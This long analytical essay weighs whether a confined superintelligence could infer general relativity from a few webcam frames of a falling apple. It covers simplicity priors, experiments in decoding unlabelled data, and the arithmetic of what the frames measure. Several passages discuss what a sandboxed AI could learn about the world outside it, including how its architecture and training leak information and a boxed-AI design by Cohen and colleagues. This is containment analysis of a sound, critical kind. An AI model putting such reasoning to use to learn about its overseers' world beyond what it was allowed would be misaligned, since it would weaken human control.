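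### Whether Einstein's theory is simpler than Newton's

If two theories make the same predictions and one is 10 bits longer, the odds against the longer one are 1,024 to 1. If it is 1,000 bits longer, the odds against it are more than 10^300 to 1, and it hardly seems to be under "direct consideration". This is why it matters which theory of gravity is shorter, a question that titotal and one of his readers have argued about.

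titotal thought the answer obvious. Newton's law takes far fewer symbols than Einstein's field equations, is much easier to compute with, and does not require space and time to curve. Somebody who had to program an apple falling in a room would use neither, he added, but would write that the force is the apple's mass times a constant, which gives the same pictures.

A reader replied to titotal that people find Newton's law simple because of how they learn physics and how little mathematics they can hold in mind. A superintelligence might know the geometry of curved spaces as well as we know that of flat ones, and in the notation of that geometry Einstein's field equations are a single short line. The reader suspected titotal of counting curved geometry as added complexity in Einstein's theory while treating flat space as self-evident. The reader also accused titotal of confusing two kinds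 of simplicity. Programmers want code that runs quickly, but the simplicity of physical laws depends on how briefly they can be stated. Programmers round positions to a fixed number of digits, for example, without believing that space comes in steps of that size.

Length and running time are indeed distinct, and Solomonoff's prior ignores running time. But the length it measures is that of a whole program that prints the data, not just the equations. A method for solving the equations therefore adds to the length, though a short, extremely slow method might add little. This is why Hutter's three pages of logic became ten pages of program. Newton's equations need a solver too, and a general-purpose one might serve both theories, so it is uncertain how much extra length Einstein's theory would need for its solver. Hutter says that even deciding between string theory and the standard model with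 gravity in this way would take "a major effort". Nobody in the dispute over Newton and Einstein has produced a comparable calculation.

titotal granted that general relativity might count as simpler for someone who already knew what Einstein knew about electromagnetism and the speed of light. The reader agreed that the theory is much more natural for someone with strong evidence for special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time without gravity, and declined to defend the three-frame claim.

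Hutter handles imperfect theories by adding to each theory's length a table of the observations it gets wrong. Given a record of planetary positions, Newton's theory needs corrections for Mercury's orbit, and the table grows as astronomers keep observing until it exceeds any extra length in Einstein's theory. Newton's theory needs no corrections for webcam footage of an apple, so the footage gives no reason to prefer Einstein's.

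### The evidence it takes to find a theory

Yudkowsky argues that evidence is needed mostly to arrive at a theory, before there is one to test. His essay *Einstein's Arrogance* begins with Arthur Eddington's 1919 expeditions, which observed a solar eclipse to test general relativity. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations contradicted the theory. Einstein answered that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

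Yudkowsky defends Einstein's confidence in general relativity, which can sound like contempt for experiment. As in his lottery example, picking the right answer from 100 million candidates takes about 27 bits of evidence. By the same arithmetic, a person with 19 bits cannot reliably find one right answer among a million, even if the search is unconscious and the result feels like a hunch. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein must have had enough evidence to single out his equations when he first thought of them. It would be a strange coincidence if he had barely enough, such as 29.5 bits for a hypothesis that required 29.3. Einstein probably had far more than he needed, so Yudkowsky thinks his confidence was justified.

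Commenters objected that Einstein may have been lucky. One, apparently the economist Robin Hanson, pointed out that most theorists believe their theories and are wrong, so Einstein could be "a lucky draw from the same process". Another suggested that for each physicist who bet on the right branch of mathematics, dozens or hundreds may have bet on the wrong one. The objection is sound, but luck can replace only some of the evidence a theory needs. If a thousand theorists guess differently, one of them can be right by luck about something that takes 10 bits to specify. A 29-bit theory would still require about 19 bits of evidence, and a theory thousands of bits long would require almost as much evidence as it would without luck. A critic writing elsewhere noted that Einstein's reasoning narrowed the possibilities without giving him the right answer, and that he could check his calculations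 against Mercury's orbit.

For a confined AI, the argument counts against the more ambitious readings of the apple sentence. Frames that do not favour general relativity cannot draw the AI's attention to it, so the AI would have to find the theory some other way, such as through a preference for certain kinds of mathematics. An ideal reasoner avoids this problem by considering every hypothesis, but in that sense it also considers every theory ever written, however absurd.

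### The choice of programming language

The length of a description depends on the language its program is written in. Any general-purpose language can run an interpreter for any other, so lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of the interpreter. *Realism about the external world* reports that researchers usually treat the choice of language as insignificant, because their theorems hold for every universal machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that Solomonoff's method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice.

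But a confined AI with three frames is far from the long run. Suppose that changing the language adds 1,000 bits to the description of the true process. The bound on the total squared error rises by about 347, which is negligible over a billion digits. But if the change adds 1,000 bits to Einstein's theory and none to Newton's, it shifts the odds between them by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the three frames do nothing to reverse that shift. Sterkenburg notes that for two fixed machines, the description lengths per digit converge as the sequence grows, but for a fixed sequence, the gap between two machines "can be literally anything". A perfectly general language could use a single symbol for Einstein's field equations.

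Averaging over every possible machine does not remove the need to choose. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that such averages form the same family of priors as before, so choosing a machine becomes choosing weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everybody agree on a minimal machine for which the necessary interpreters are short. This seems a good way to exclude rigged languages, but two machines that aren't rigged could easily differ by 20 bits on the length of a theory of gravity, which changes its prior probability by a factor of about a million. titotal's reader made much the same complaint in suggesting that flat space had been assumed without counting the bits needed to describe it.

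The convergence theorem does not justify favoring simplicity either. Hutter gives a more general form of the bound that replaces the description length with the logarithm of one over the prior's weight on the truth. A prior that arbitrarily gave Einstein's theory a million times the weight of Newton's would converge too. Sterkenburg concludes that the guarantee comes from giving every computable process some weight, and doubts that Occam's razor adds anything. In his 2009 paper, Hutter defends the razor on the ground that simpler theories are more likely to predict correctly. If he is right about our universe, a simplicity prior will do well here, but a reasoner that had seen three frames could not yet know that.

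### Ideal reasoners and possible ones

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable method can learn to predict every computable sequence. Given any computable method, a program can run it and at each step output a digit to which the method gave a probability of 50 per cent or less. The resulting sequence is computable, because a program produces it, but the method never learns to predict it. A superintelligence that runs on a computer must therefore fail to predict some sequences that another program predicts perfectly.

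A computer can approximate the ideal more and more closely, but it cannot in general know how close it has come, and it has to stop somewhere to make a prediction. The amount of computation required is the more pressing difficulty. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, design an idealised AI that works in a sealed room with a human operator. Their proof that the AI learns to perform as well as a human mentor assumes that it gives the true world some prior probability. They say this assumption makes the design extremely intractable, because the AI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many other worlds. Trying every program under a kilobyte is also infeasible, since there are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ of them, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

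These computational demands affect what a reasoner would believe as well as how long it would take. The short bridge rules that Hutter's figures suggest are available only to a reasoner that can simulate the whole universe and locate the camera in it. Any other reasoner must model the lens, the planet and the apple separately, and each model makes its hypothesis longer. A sceptic in the discussion of titotal's essay added that ordinary computers cannot faithfully simulate most quantum systems in a reasonable time, so a limited reasoner would settle on a workable approximation before it reached quantum field theory.

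The defender of the under-a-kilobyte estimate replied that a superintelligence need not simulate anything in full. It could build rough models of what it sees, then look for simple theories that would reduce to them, using patterns such as symmetry as a guide. Physicists do work in roughly this way, so the reply is plausible, but it relies on an expectation that clever shortcuts will be good enough, which Solomonoff's bound does not establish. A reasoner with limited memory or time may also want a prior that reflects those limits. Cohen and colleagues use one based on how much information a hypothesis has to store, and other researchers have proposed priors that penalise slow programs. The programmer's falling apple, which titotal's reader dismissed as a confusion between speed and simplicity, would do well under a prior of that kind.

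### What a real system already holds

A physical reasoner might also start with advantages that the ideal one lacks. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* treats prior knowledge as part of the machine that runs hypotheses, so a reasoner's starting point includes everything its programs can look up. If the machine contains a library of a million theories, a hypothesis can pick out general relativity with a 20-bit reference, while a reasoner without the library would have to write the theory out. A language model that has read about Einstein is in roughly this position, so if it mentions general relativity after seeing three frames of an apple, that is very little evidence of what the frames contain.

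Training is the most obvious source of such knowledge. Evolution is another. A foal can walk within hours of birth because natural selection has fitted its body and brain to gravity and solid ground. An AI evolved in a simulated world might likewise begin with habits suited to that world, without ever being given a description of it.

A system's architecture, the fixed plan of its computations, can also contain knowledge. Many image-recognition networks apply the same small filter to every patch of a picture, which builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a shape means much the same wherever it appears. Both are true of photographs because of facts about light, lenses and solid objects. If an AI's makers removed every physics textbook from its training data but kept such a network, they would still be giving it the information that its data were pictures,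 and roughly what kind. An AI without that help would receive the falling apple as a long row of numbers, and would have to discover that they formed a picture.

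## Working out what the data stand for

Several people have tested how hard it is to work out what a row of digits stands for by giving others an unlabelled file and seeing how far they got. Their results varied widely.

### From a row of digits to a scene

The uncompressed webcam picture of seven million binary digits uses eight digits each for a pixel's red, green and blue. The first clue to this layout is that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the leading digit of a red value tends to match the leading digit of the next red value, 24 places later. The last digits match less often, because camera noise and slight changes in brightness alter them. This pattern of strong and weak matches recurs every eight digits, which suggests that each value has eight digits. The matches are closest 24 places apart, which suggests that the values come in threes.

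The reasoner then needs the width of the grid. It can lay the pixels out at each possible width and measure how much each pixel differs from the one below it. At the right width, the pixels it compares are neighbours in the scene, so the average difference is smallest.

Hector Zenil, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, and his colleagues have automated a more general version of this search. Hutson (2023), in *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*, explains that their software tries every number of dimensions and every size, so it would arrange 100 digits as a line, a 10-by-10 square, a 4-by-5-by-5 block and so on. The software gives each arrangement two scores. For the first, it cuts the arrangement into small patches and looks them up in a catalogue of the outputs of trillions of tiny programs. A patch that many programs print counts as orderly,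 much as Solomonoff induction gives more weight to data that short programs produce. The second score is how far a lossless image compressor can shrink the whole arrangement.

The team tried the method on the picture that the Arecibo radio telescope sent into space in 1974, which is 23 pixels wide and 73 tall. When they enlarged it to a width of 138 pixels and tested widths up to 200, 138 scored highest. With the original picture, the width of 23 still stood out after they flipped a quarter of the digits. The method also recovered the layout of an audio file and a three-dimensional medical scan.

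The method fails on data that look random and finds only the layout. As Hutson notes, a shape in the recovered picture might be an alien body, a spacecraft, an equation or a smudge. The work had not yet been peer reviewed when he described it.

The last step is to guess that the grid is a flat view of solid objects. In a 2022 online argument about Yudkowsky's apple, one defender of the idea pointed out that this guess takes little physics. A program that follows rays from a point, through a grid, to a few spheres and planes needs only geometry, and a working one fits in 35 lines of code. A red ball above a green plane, with a bright lamp to one side, might reproduce an apple over a lawn in fewer digits than a flat red disc with complicated shading. The defender thought that a patient alien mathematician would come to this idea within its first million guesses.

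Critics replied that the defender was relying on human experience. One asked how a reasoner with a single frame would know that its world had three dimensions. Another estimated that a very compact ray-tracing program takes 64 bytes (a byte is eight binary digits). A computer that used every atom in the Milky Way for a century, by the same estimate, could exhaustively test programs only up to about 30 bytes long. The defender answered that nobody would search that way, and that a good mathematician would try the most elegant ideas first. This answer is reasonable, but the trials described below cannot settle the question, because every human solver already knew that pictures show solid objects.

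### What breaks the steps

The first steps depend on repetition in the data, which compression removes. A JPEG file, the usual format for photographs, stores the strengths of wave patterns in small blocks of the picture and discards fine detail. Most video files store how each frame differs from the last. Neither kind of file contains a grid of colour values. The defender admitted that the method might not work on a JPEG, and that decoding a common video format could be harder than all the other steps together.

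If the data are structured irregularly, a reasoner has to consider many more layouts. The most persistent sceptic in the argument, who had decoded unfamiliar formats before, counted 1,953 ways to divide a 64-digit pixel among three colours, 39,711 ways among four and 595,665 among five. A file may also begin with a header of unknown length, which shifts everything after it. Another participant objected that most of these layouts are absurd and deserve very little prior probability. This objection considerably weakens the argument from the count, though it assumes that the reasoner shares our sense of what is absurd.

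Raw camera files are hard to interpret because each cell on the sensor usually records only one colour, through a mosaic of filters, and software later blends neighbouring cells into full-colour pixels. Manufacturers also seldom document their formats and often change them between models.

Encryption is the hardest obstacle. Even the defender gave up on a file of a million zeros encrypted with a secret passphrase. An ideal reasoner could find the answer, because a short program containing the passphrase and the encryption method would reproduce the file. But if the key were 256 random bits, a real reasoner that found no flaw in the encryption would have to search about 10⁷⁷ possible keys.

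### Puzzles about programs

The argument led one participant to run a contest in the summer of 2022. They posted a file of 134,080 binary digits on an online forum, with a story about a friend at NASA who wanted to know what it was. Contestants had two weeks to describe the process that had generated the file, ideally with a short program. Forum members solved it in two days.

Some people noticed that the file repeated itself in blocks of 64 digits. Another person read each block in the standard computer format for fractional numbers and found that the first values were short decimals such as 1.3 and 2.1, and that a number was sometimes followed by its negative. The person who eventually solved it saw that some numbers were half of earlier ones and worked out the rest of the rule.

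The generating program keeps a queue, which starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. If the first two numbers both lie between −2 and 2, the program removes them and adds three numbers to the end: their product plus 1, the first minus the second, and the second minus the first. Otherwise it removes only the first number and adds half of it to the end. Because 2.1 is too large, the first two steps add 0.65 and 1.05. The third step takes −0.5 and 0.65 and adds 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. The solver wrote a program of about 15 lines that reproduced the file exactly, so the rule is almost certainly right.

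The sceptic's claim that unknown files are hard to decode had excluded trivial encodings, so the sceptic was disappointed that the setter had used a standard number format. The setter agreed that the puzzle was too easy, because the file also contained every number the program had produced, whereas a real measurement would capture only a little of a larger process. Even so, the setter counted the result as "one point for the power of intelligence". It is weak evidence, since the solvers succeeded so quickly partly because they knew how computers store numbers. The story about aliens did, however, lead many of them to distrust the right answer at first.

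A harder puzzle, *Challenge*, soon followed. Its program was about as short as the first puzzle's and used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, but took nearly ten minutes to run. The setter expected nobody to solve it, and wanted partly to show how hard it is for people to work out even fairly simple programs from their output. Nobody had posted a solution there by May 2024, and none seems to have appeared since. This is only weak evidence that the puzzle is beyond human ability, because one commenter suspected that people had spent their effort and interest on the first. But it does show that a short program's output need not have a visible pattern. In the first puzzle, each number depended simply on one or two earlier numbers, which gave solvers something to notice.

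Poul-Henning Kamp, a Danish programmer, set a more realistic test in the computing magazine ACM Queue. He published the contents of a memory chip from a real device whose processor had no public documentation, and asked readers in early 2012 what they could deduce from the code alone. One group reconstructed most of the processor's instructions in about five days. They could tell that the machine came from Earth, but not from what part of the world or roughly how old it was. Then, while reading about another processor, they found a diagram that matched their findings, searched for the name on it and identified the device. Kamp was impressed by their work but disqualified them for using outside information.

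Nobody wrote that code as a puzzle, so it is better evidence of what skilled people can extract from an unfamiliar file. Still, as one reader objected, code written by humans is very different from code written by aliens, and the group already knew a great deal about processors of that kind. They worked out from the digits how the machine operated, but needed a web search to identify it.

### From format to meaning

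Astronomers have run similar trials with pretend messages from other civilisations. In 1962 the American astronomer Frank Drake sent colleagues a string of digits that encoded a picture. Only Bernard Oliver replied, with a string of his own that formed a picture of an olive in a martini glass. Oliver had evidently worked out that the digits formed a grid, but the contents of Drake's picture were very hard to interpret. An electronics engineer deciphered the message about a year later, after seeing it in a magazine for amateur code-breakers.

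The astronomer René Heller ran a much larger trial in 2016. He posted 1,902,341 binary digits on Twitter and Facebook and asked six questions about the supposed senders (Heller 2018, *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media*). The number of digits is the product of three primes, 7, 359 and 757, which hints at seven pages of 359 by 757 pixels. The first page is a frame that marks the page size, the second counts from 0 to 756, and the third lists prime numbers. The other four show a wave, an alien, a transmitter and some astronomical bodies, each under two large numbers that give a length and a time.

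Heller received 305 replies in a little over five weeks, including questions, requests for hints and insults. Sixty-six contained correct solutions, from 71 people. Nobody knows how many others looked at the digits and gave up. Only about half of the solutions were fully independent. Few submissions were correct before 7 May, when somebody posted a spoiler on Reddit, and most were correct after that. Heller had also offered hints, including that the digits were the black and white pixels of an image.

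Most people who replied recognised the frame but had more trouble with the numbers. Many took the time above the wave to be its period, but Heller meant the 50 years the message had spent travelling. Some noticed that the lengths nearly fitted the Planck length, a tiny unit built from constants of nature. Heller had used a modified version, about 2.5 times longer, so with the ordinary unit, the alien would have been just under a metre tall.

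The solvers could correct this because Heller had told them the radio frequency, which was not in the digits. It corresponds to a wavelength of 66.3 centimetres. The number above the alien is about 3.7 times the number above the wave, so the alien is 2.45 metres tall. A reader with only the digits could have worked out the ratio but not the height, unless they guessed the exact unit.

Heller's questions also told people to look for a body height and a lifespan. He says no one has yet shown that anyone would read the numbers that way without the questions. He also says that he could mark each answer right or wrong, but a real message might have several equally plausible interpretations. Half of his successful solvers had a bachelor's degree or a doctorate, mostly in natural sciences, though two were still at school.

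A later trial shows more clearly that recovering a message's format can be very different from understanding it. In May 2023 a European Space Agency (ESA) Mars orbiter transmitted a message that the artist Daniela de Paulis had devised with collaborators. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), three observatories on Earth received the signal, and about 5,000 volunteers took ten days to extract the message from the recording, an image of five clusters of white dots.

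Nobody knew at first what the dots meant. Scientific American reported that volunteers' suggestions included a star map, Morse code, molecules and the appearance of the aliens. After a year, a father and daughter found the solution by treating the image as the starting position of a cellular automaton and running it. The dots moved and then formed diagrams of five amino acids, in which blocks of 1, 6, 7 and 8 pixels represented hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, matching their atomic numbers. ScienceAlert quotes one of the solvers as finding the meaning "absolutely obvious", as did a friend who was a chemist. It would have been much less obvious to someone who had never seen a drawing of a molecule.

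All three messages had authors who wanted to be understood, as do the aliens in *That Alien Message*, but a webcam does nothing to help viewers interpret its footage.

### Whether a file has one reading

The sceptic claimed that a single file has no unique interpretation, which is a stronger claim than that decoding is hard. Suppose a sensor on the Hubble Space Telescope records the pressure as one byte every second for two weeks, and every reading is zero. The result is 1,209,600 identical bytes. But two sensors that each took 604,800 one-byte readings would produce the same file, and so would 241,920 one-byte readings, each with a four-byte time stamp. Even a reasoner that guessed the layout could not tell whether the values were in kilopascals, pounds per square inch or raw volts, which can't be converted to pressure without the sensor's calibration table. More files of the same kind would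 usually fit every interpretation equally well.

Engineers decode unknown formats by interacting with the software that reads and writes them, the sceptic explained. They save a video game, change the character's name, save it again and see which bytes have changed. They also alter a file and load it, because an error message about a negative time, for instance, shows that the altered bytes represent a time. To decode a camera's raw format, they photograph a white wall or a checkerboard. Each experiment rules out some of the interpretations that a single file leaves open. Even then, engineers sometimes learn that a certain byte must be 203 and never find out why.

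Comparing neighbouring pixels can usually identify the right layout of a photograph, because the right layout usually scores better than the wrong ones. Zenil's results suggest that the approach extends to other kinds of data. The sceptic also tried to prove that it could not work, because there are vastly more possible images than possible scores, so many images must share each score. That is true, but the reasoner has only one file and only needs to compare different layouts of it. The score cannot distinguish a picture from its mirror image, or from a copy with red and blue exchanged, because the differences between neighbouring pixels are the same.

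The defender replied that the shortest program that reproduces a file determines how to interpret the file. On this view, predicting the data well and understanding them are nearly always the same thing. The best possible compressor for a photograph would therefore contain a model of the objects in it, a method of rendering them and a table of corrections.

This answers part of the objection. The 15-line program in the first contest is so much shorter than the file that no rival description deserves much attention. But the shortest program for the Hubble file prints 1,209,600 zero bytes and contains no information about pressure or telescopes. Even for richer data, a short program may capture the structure without revealing what the values measure. A program that simulated the telescope, its sensor and the file would establish the units, but it would be far too long to be the preferred explanation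 of those zeros.

The sceptic then built a file of more than a million bytes to test the defender's prediction about photographs. It imitated a transmission from an alien sensor, with an opening marker, a header, a check digit after every six digits of data, a mosaic of colour filters and added noise. One person split the digits into sevens, ignored most of them and saw a picture in shades of grey, although the sceptic had expected solvers to need the format before they could see anything. The same person soon explained the check digits and the filters, and found the formula that turned each original colour value into a noisy 24-digit one. A reverse image search identified the picture as a stock photograph of bismuth, a metal that forms rainbow-coloured crystals. The solver also recognised faint blocks left by JPEG compression, which the sceptic had not known about.

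The solvers recovered the format almost completely, but the result did not support the prediction about compression. One solver's best estimate for the compressed data was 741,809 bytes, of which 465,255 encoded random noise. A general-purpose compressor handled the rest, and no part of the description modelled a crystal. The solver thought that a three-dimensional model would take up more space than it saved for a single picture, but might save space overall with dozens or hundreds of photographs from different angles. An ideal reasoner might have found a shorter program that did contain a crystal. The solvers' search for a shorter description led them to the sensor and the file format, but they identified the object by finding the photograph online.

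A confined AI might be able to skip much of this work. One participant pointed out that developers usually give images to neural networks as plain arrays of colour values, because compressed files would make learning harder. The AI would then start with the grid. It would still have to work out that the grid shows solid objects, a step that none of these trials has tested.

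## What a few frames of a falling apple show about physics

If a confined AI treats its frames as pictures of a solid apple moving past a fixed camera, we can work out how much physics they contain largely by arithmetic.

### What three frames measure

Imagine a webcam that records 30 frames a second, with the 640 pixels of its width spanning one metre of the scene, so that each pixel covers 1.56 millimetres. Somebody lets go of the apple at the moment of the first frame, and it falls with the usual acceleration, g, of 9.81 metres per second squared. After t seconds it has fallen ½gt²:

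| Frame | Time (seconds) | Distance fallen (mm) | Distance fallen (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 5.45 | 3.49 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 21.8 | 13.95 |

The apple moves 3.49 pixels between the first two frames and 10.46 between the second and the third. The difference between those distances, called the second difference, is about 7 pixels, or 10.9 millimetres. It equals g multiplied by the square of the time between frames, and it would be the same if somebody had thrown the apple instead of dropping it. If the apple had moved at a steady speed, the second difference would be zero.

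Suppose the AI can locate the apple's centre in each frame with a typical error of a tenth of a pixel. To get the second difference, it adds the first and third positions and subtracts twice the second, which combines the errors into one of √6 × 0.1, or 0.245 pixels. When two hypotheses predict values that differ by d, and the measurement has a typical error of s (with the usual bell-shaped spread), the evidence for the true hypothesis averages

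d² / (2s² ln 2) bits

With d = 6.98 pixels and s = 0.245 pixels, this gives about 585 bits of evidence for acceleration over steady motion, or a few bits fewer if the AI has to estimate the size of the acceleration from the same frames. Either amount would outweigh any sensible prior favouring steady motion.

Three frames cannot show that the apple's acceleration is constant, because a path of constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly. Testing this requires at least a fourth frame. If the picture is 480 pixels high, the apple stays in view for about 12 frames, and the distance it falls between frames increases ten times, by about 7 pixels each time. A constant acceleration would therefore be clear within half a second.

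The AI would still not know the strength of gravity in metres per second squared, because it could measure only in pixels and frames. A model apple one-sixth the size, falling on the Moon in front of a camera one-sixth as far away, would produce the same pixels.

### What general relativity changes

For a planet of a given mass M and radius r, general relativity predicts a slightly stronger pull at the surface than Newton's theory does:

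g ≈ (GM/r²) × (1 + GM/rc²)

Here G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. For the Earth, GM is 3.99 × 10¹⁴ m³/s² and r is 6.37 × 10⁶ metres, so the extra term GM/rc² is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. It lengthens the 10.9-millimetre second difference by 7.6 × 10⁻¹² metres, less than a tenth of the width of a hydrogen atom. The two theories differ by 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ pixels.

Dividing this by the error of 0.245 pixels gives 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the formula for the average evidence then gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits per clip. To collect ten bits, an AI would need about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ such clips, or more than 100 million years of footage, and the errors would all have to be independent.

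Even this tiny figure assumes that the AI knows the planet's mass and radius precisely enough to calculate what each theory predicts. It knows neither, so it has to use the value of g that best fits the frames. Newton's theory with a g that is 7 parts in ten billion larger predicts exactly the same three positions as Einstein's, so the frames provide no evidence for one theory over the other. A longer clip would leave some differences that depend on the apple's speed, but at one metre per second these are about one part in 10¹⁷. By the third frame, air resistance reduces the apple's acceleration by about one part in 2,000, which is nearly a million times the relativistic correction to g.

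### Two apples and an unseen planet

titotal reaches the same verdict by asking what in the footage would suggest that masses attract each other. If two apples fall side by side, they speed up at the same rate and do not move towards each other. He argues that this observation points against Newtonian gravity for anyone who has never heard of the Earth.

His example has two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart. He correctly puts the force between them at around 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons (2.7 × 10⁻¹² is closer), but then gives nearly the same number for their acceleration. Dividing the force by 0.1 kilograms gives 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, about 13 times his figure. Each apple would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, rather than the 0.1 he gives. Left alone in empty space, the apples would touch after a little over a day, rather than his five days.

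The correction does not help the AI, because 1.3 nanometres is less than a millionth of a pixel. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, which is more than seven billion times the apples' gravitational pull on each other.

He is less convincing when he treats the missing attraction as evidence against Newton. Newton's theory also predicts that no attraction will be visible on a webcam, so the likelihood ratio between it and a theory without attraction is 1. The real obstacle is the theory's low prior probability, because to explain the fall it needs an unseen object 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times farther away. A reader replied that any reasoner would suppose the world to be larger than the picture, and that a planet is a reasonable guess for one that has thought of attraction. This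 seems right, since stating the order of magnitude of the planet's mass takes only about five bits, and most other explanations of the fall also need something outside the picture.

There are many such explanations. Besides the accelerating spaceship, titotal suggests that the ground may exert a constant force on everything, that objects may carry an unseen property like electric charge, or that they may simply speed up downwards unless something stops them. A theory of attraction also has to specify how the force changes with distance. Over a metre of height, a pull that follows Newton's inverse-square law weakens by 3 parts in ten million, and one that follows an inverse-cube law weakens by nearly 5. The two laws' predictions for the second difference therefore differ by about a millionth of a pixel.

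One reader defended the inverse-square law as the natural choice in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads evenly from a point weakens in proportion as the area of the sphere it covers grows. The physicist agreed that the law would be worth considering, but replied that three frames give no evidence that the force varies with distance.

Yudkowsky also suggested that one frame of a bent blade of grass might be enough. The frame has the same weakness as the falling apple, but worse, because the AI does not know how dense or stiff the grass is. A blade twice as stiff, under gravity twice as strong, would bend into the same shape.

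The two apples provide one useful clue, which is that objects of different size, and presumably different mass, fall alike to within the few per cent that the frames can measure. Many theories with a charge-like property predict otherwise, since the ratio of charge to mass usually varies from one object to another. In Newton's theory, the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on only by coincidence. Einstein made this equality a foundation of general relativity. A reasoner that distrusts coincidences might therefore become interested in Einstein's idea after watching a few objects fall, but only because of its taste in theories, since Newton's theory with the equality assumed predicts the same footage.

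### Mercury and the rendered apple

The observations that favoured Einstein over Newton came from astronomy. titotal cites Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. titotal gives the excess as 38 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), which was the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's estimate in 1859. The accepted value, which general relativity explains, is 43 arcseconds. titotal also cites the 1.75-arcsecond bending of starlight that grazes the Sun.

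If a webcam's view is 60 degrees wide, each pixel covers about 340 arcseconds. An anomaly of 43 arcseconds a century would take nearly eight centuries to reach one pixel, and the bending of starlight is about 0.005 pixels. So neither of titotal's numerical slips affects his conclusion about general relativity, which the calculation from the three frames independently supports. Even a view of the night sky behind the apple would hardly help unless the camera were much better.

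He reveals at the end of his essay that the apple came from a computer-generated video and the grass from a project in Blender, a graphics program. The code for neither includes Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity, so he concludes that nobody could derive general relativity from the two pictures. He adds that an AI has to consider that its own world may be a simulation, whose makers would not bother with general relativity just to make an apple fall. A commenter thought art was an even bigger problem, since an animator need not follow any physics.

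The rendered apple proves less than he claims. A picture can be evidence about the outside world if it correlates with that world, even if gravity moved nothing in it. An animator who has watched real apples fall will draw them speeding up, so the drawing is evidence about real apples. A physics textbook can likewise convey general relativity without being a recording of falling objects. But the rendered apple does show that an AI cannot assume the objects in its pictures obey the laws of its makers' world, which makes anything it infers harder to rely on.

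### Isolating a force

titotal's broader point is that scientists learn laws by isolating one variable at a time, and he illustrates it with the English scientist Henry Cavendish, who measured the gravitational pull between lead balls in 1798. Cavendish hung two small balls from the ends of a rod, and hung the rod from a thin wire so that the Earth's downward pull could not turn it. He placed balls of about 160 kilograms near the small ones. At the same distance, each pulled about 1,600 times as hard as a 0.1-kilogram apple would. He also enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. Then he moved the large balls to the other side and watched the rod swing the other way, which a steady twist in the wire would not have caused.

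An AI that could only watch videos could not isolate the gravitational pull between two apples. Even if it averaged an enormous number of videos of pairs of apples and found a slight drift together, air flowing around the apples might also push them together in every video, and averaging would not remove that effect.

The essay goes too far, though, in claiming that an AI could not deduce the laws of physics without experiments. Newton relied heavily on the motions of the Moon and planets, which he could only watch. The solar system makes gravity's effects easy to isolate, because space contains almost no air, the Sun outweighs everything else, and the planets orbit at very different distances. Passive observation can replace an experiment when the quantity being studied varies while the others stay nearly constant. In a video of an apple falling in a room, almost nothing relevant varies.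 An AI would learn more about gravity from a few rough sightings of each planet over several years than from any number of frames of the apple.

### Light, shadow and colour

Several readers thought titotal had focused on the wrong part of the picture. A handful of numbers can describe the fall, but the apple's surface also shows shading, reflections, and perhaps drops of water. One reader proposed a route from these effects to Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, then to special relativity, and then to general relativity.

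Shadows carry more information than the essay suggests. The Sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, so the edge of a shadow cast from a metre away is blurred over about 9 millimetres, or six pixels. The video doesn't show the sky, but an AI could infer from this blur and the parallel shadows of different objects that the light comes from something very distant and therefore very large. These clues would not reveal how distant or how large the source is.

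The AI could not infer relativity from the frames because they reveal too little about the speed of light. If light were slow, the apple's shadow would lag behind the apple. The smallest lag the AI could notice is about a tenth of a pixel, or 0.16 millimetres. At 0.65 metres per second, the apple falls that far in 0.24 milliseconds. The frames could therefore show, at best, that light crosses a metre in less than 0.24 milliseconds, which means it travels faster than about 4 kilometres per second. Its real speed is about 70,000 times greater, and the frames would fit equally well with light that arrives instantly.

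Colour looks more promising, because it once led physicists to quantum theory. Before 1900, theory implied that a glowing body should shine more brightly at shorter wavelengths, without limit. One reader thought an AI could notice that this prediction fails by looking at a blade of grass, if its camera could see ultraviolet light as bees do. The old theory is badly wrong even in visible light. It predicts that a glowing body is 3.2 times as bright at a blue wavelength of 450 nanometres as at an orange-red one of 600, but a body as hot as the Sun's surface is almost equally bright at both.

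A webcam would probably conceal the discrepancy. Each of a pixel's three colour values measures the total light that passes through a broad filter, so many mixtures of wavelengths produce the same three values. Most cameras also rescale their red and blue values until white objects look white, which removes this kind of imbalance. Even without the rescaling, the AI would need to know which wavelengths the filters pass and that the light source shines because it is hot. titotal adds that the colour of a glowing body depends on its temperature, and the AI does not know what temperature is.

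The way the drops of water bend light would reveal something about water, but at 640 pixels to the metre, a drop 3 millimetres wide covers only about two pixels.

### What apples need in order to exist

Other replies start from the fact that the apple exists. One reader argued that a purely Newtonian world could not contain apples or grass, because they depend on chemistry and nuclear reactions. A superintelligence might simulate worlds with many different laws, keep those that produce life, and find that quantum mechanics with general relativity does much better than Newton's physics at producing it. Other readers made the same argument about the camera's makers, since most imaginable laws would not produce anyone who could build a camera.

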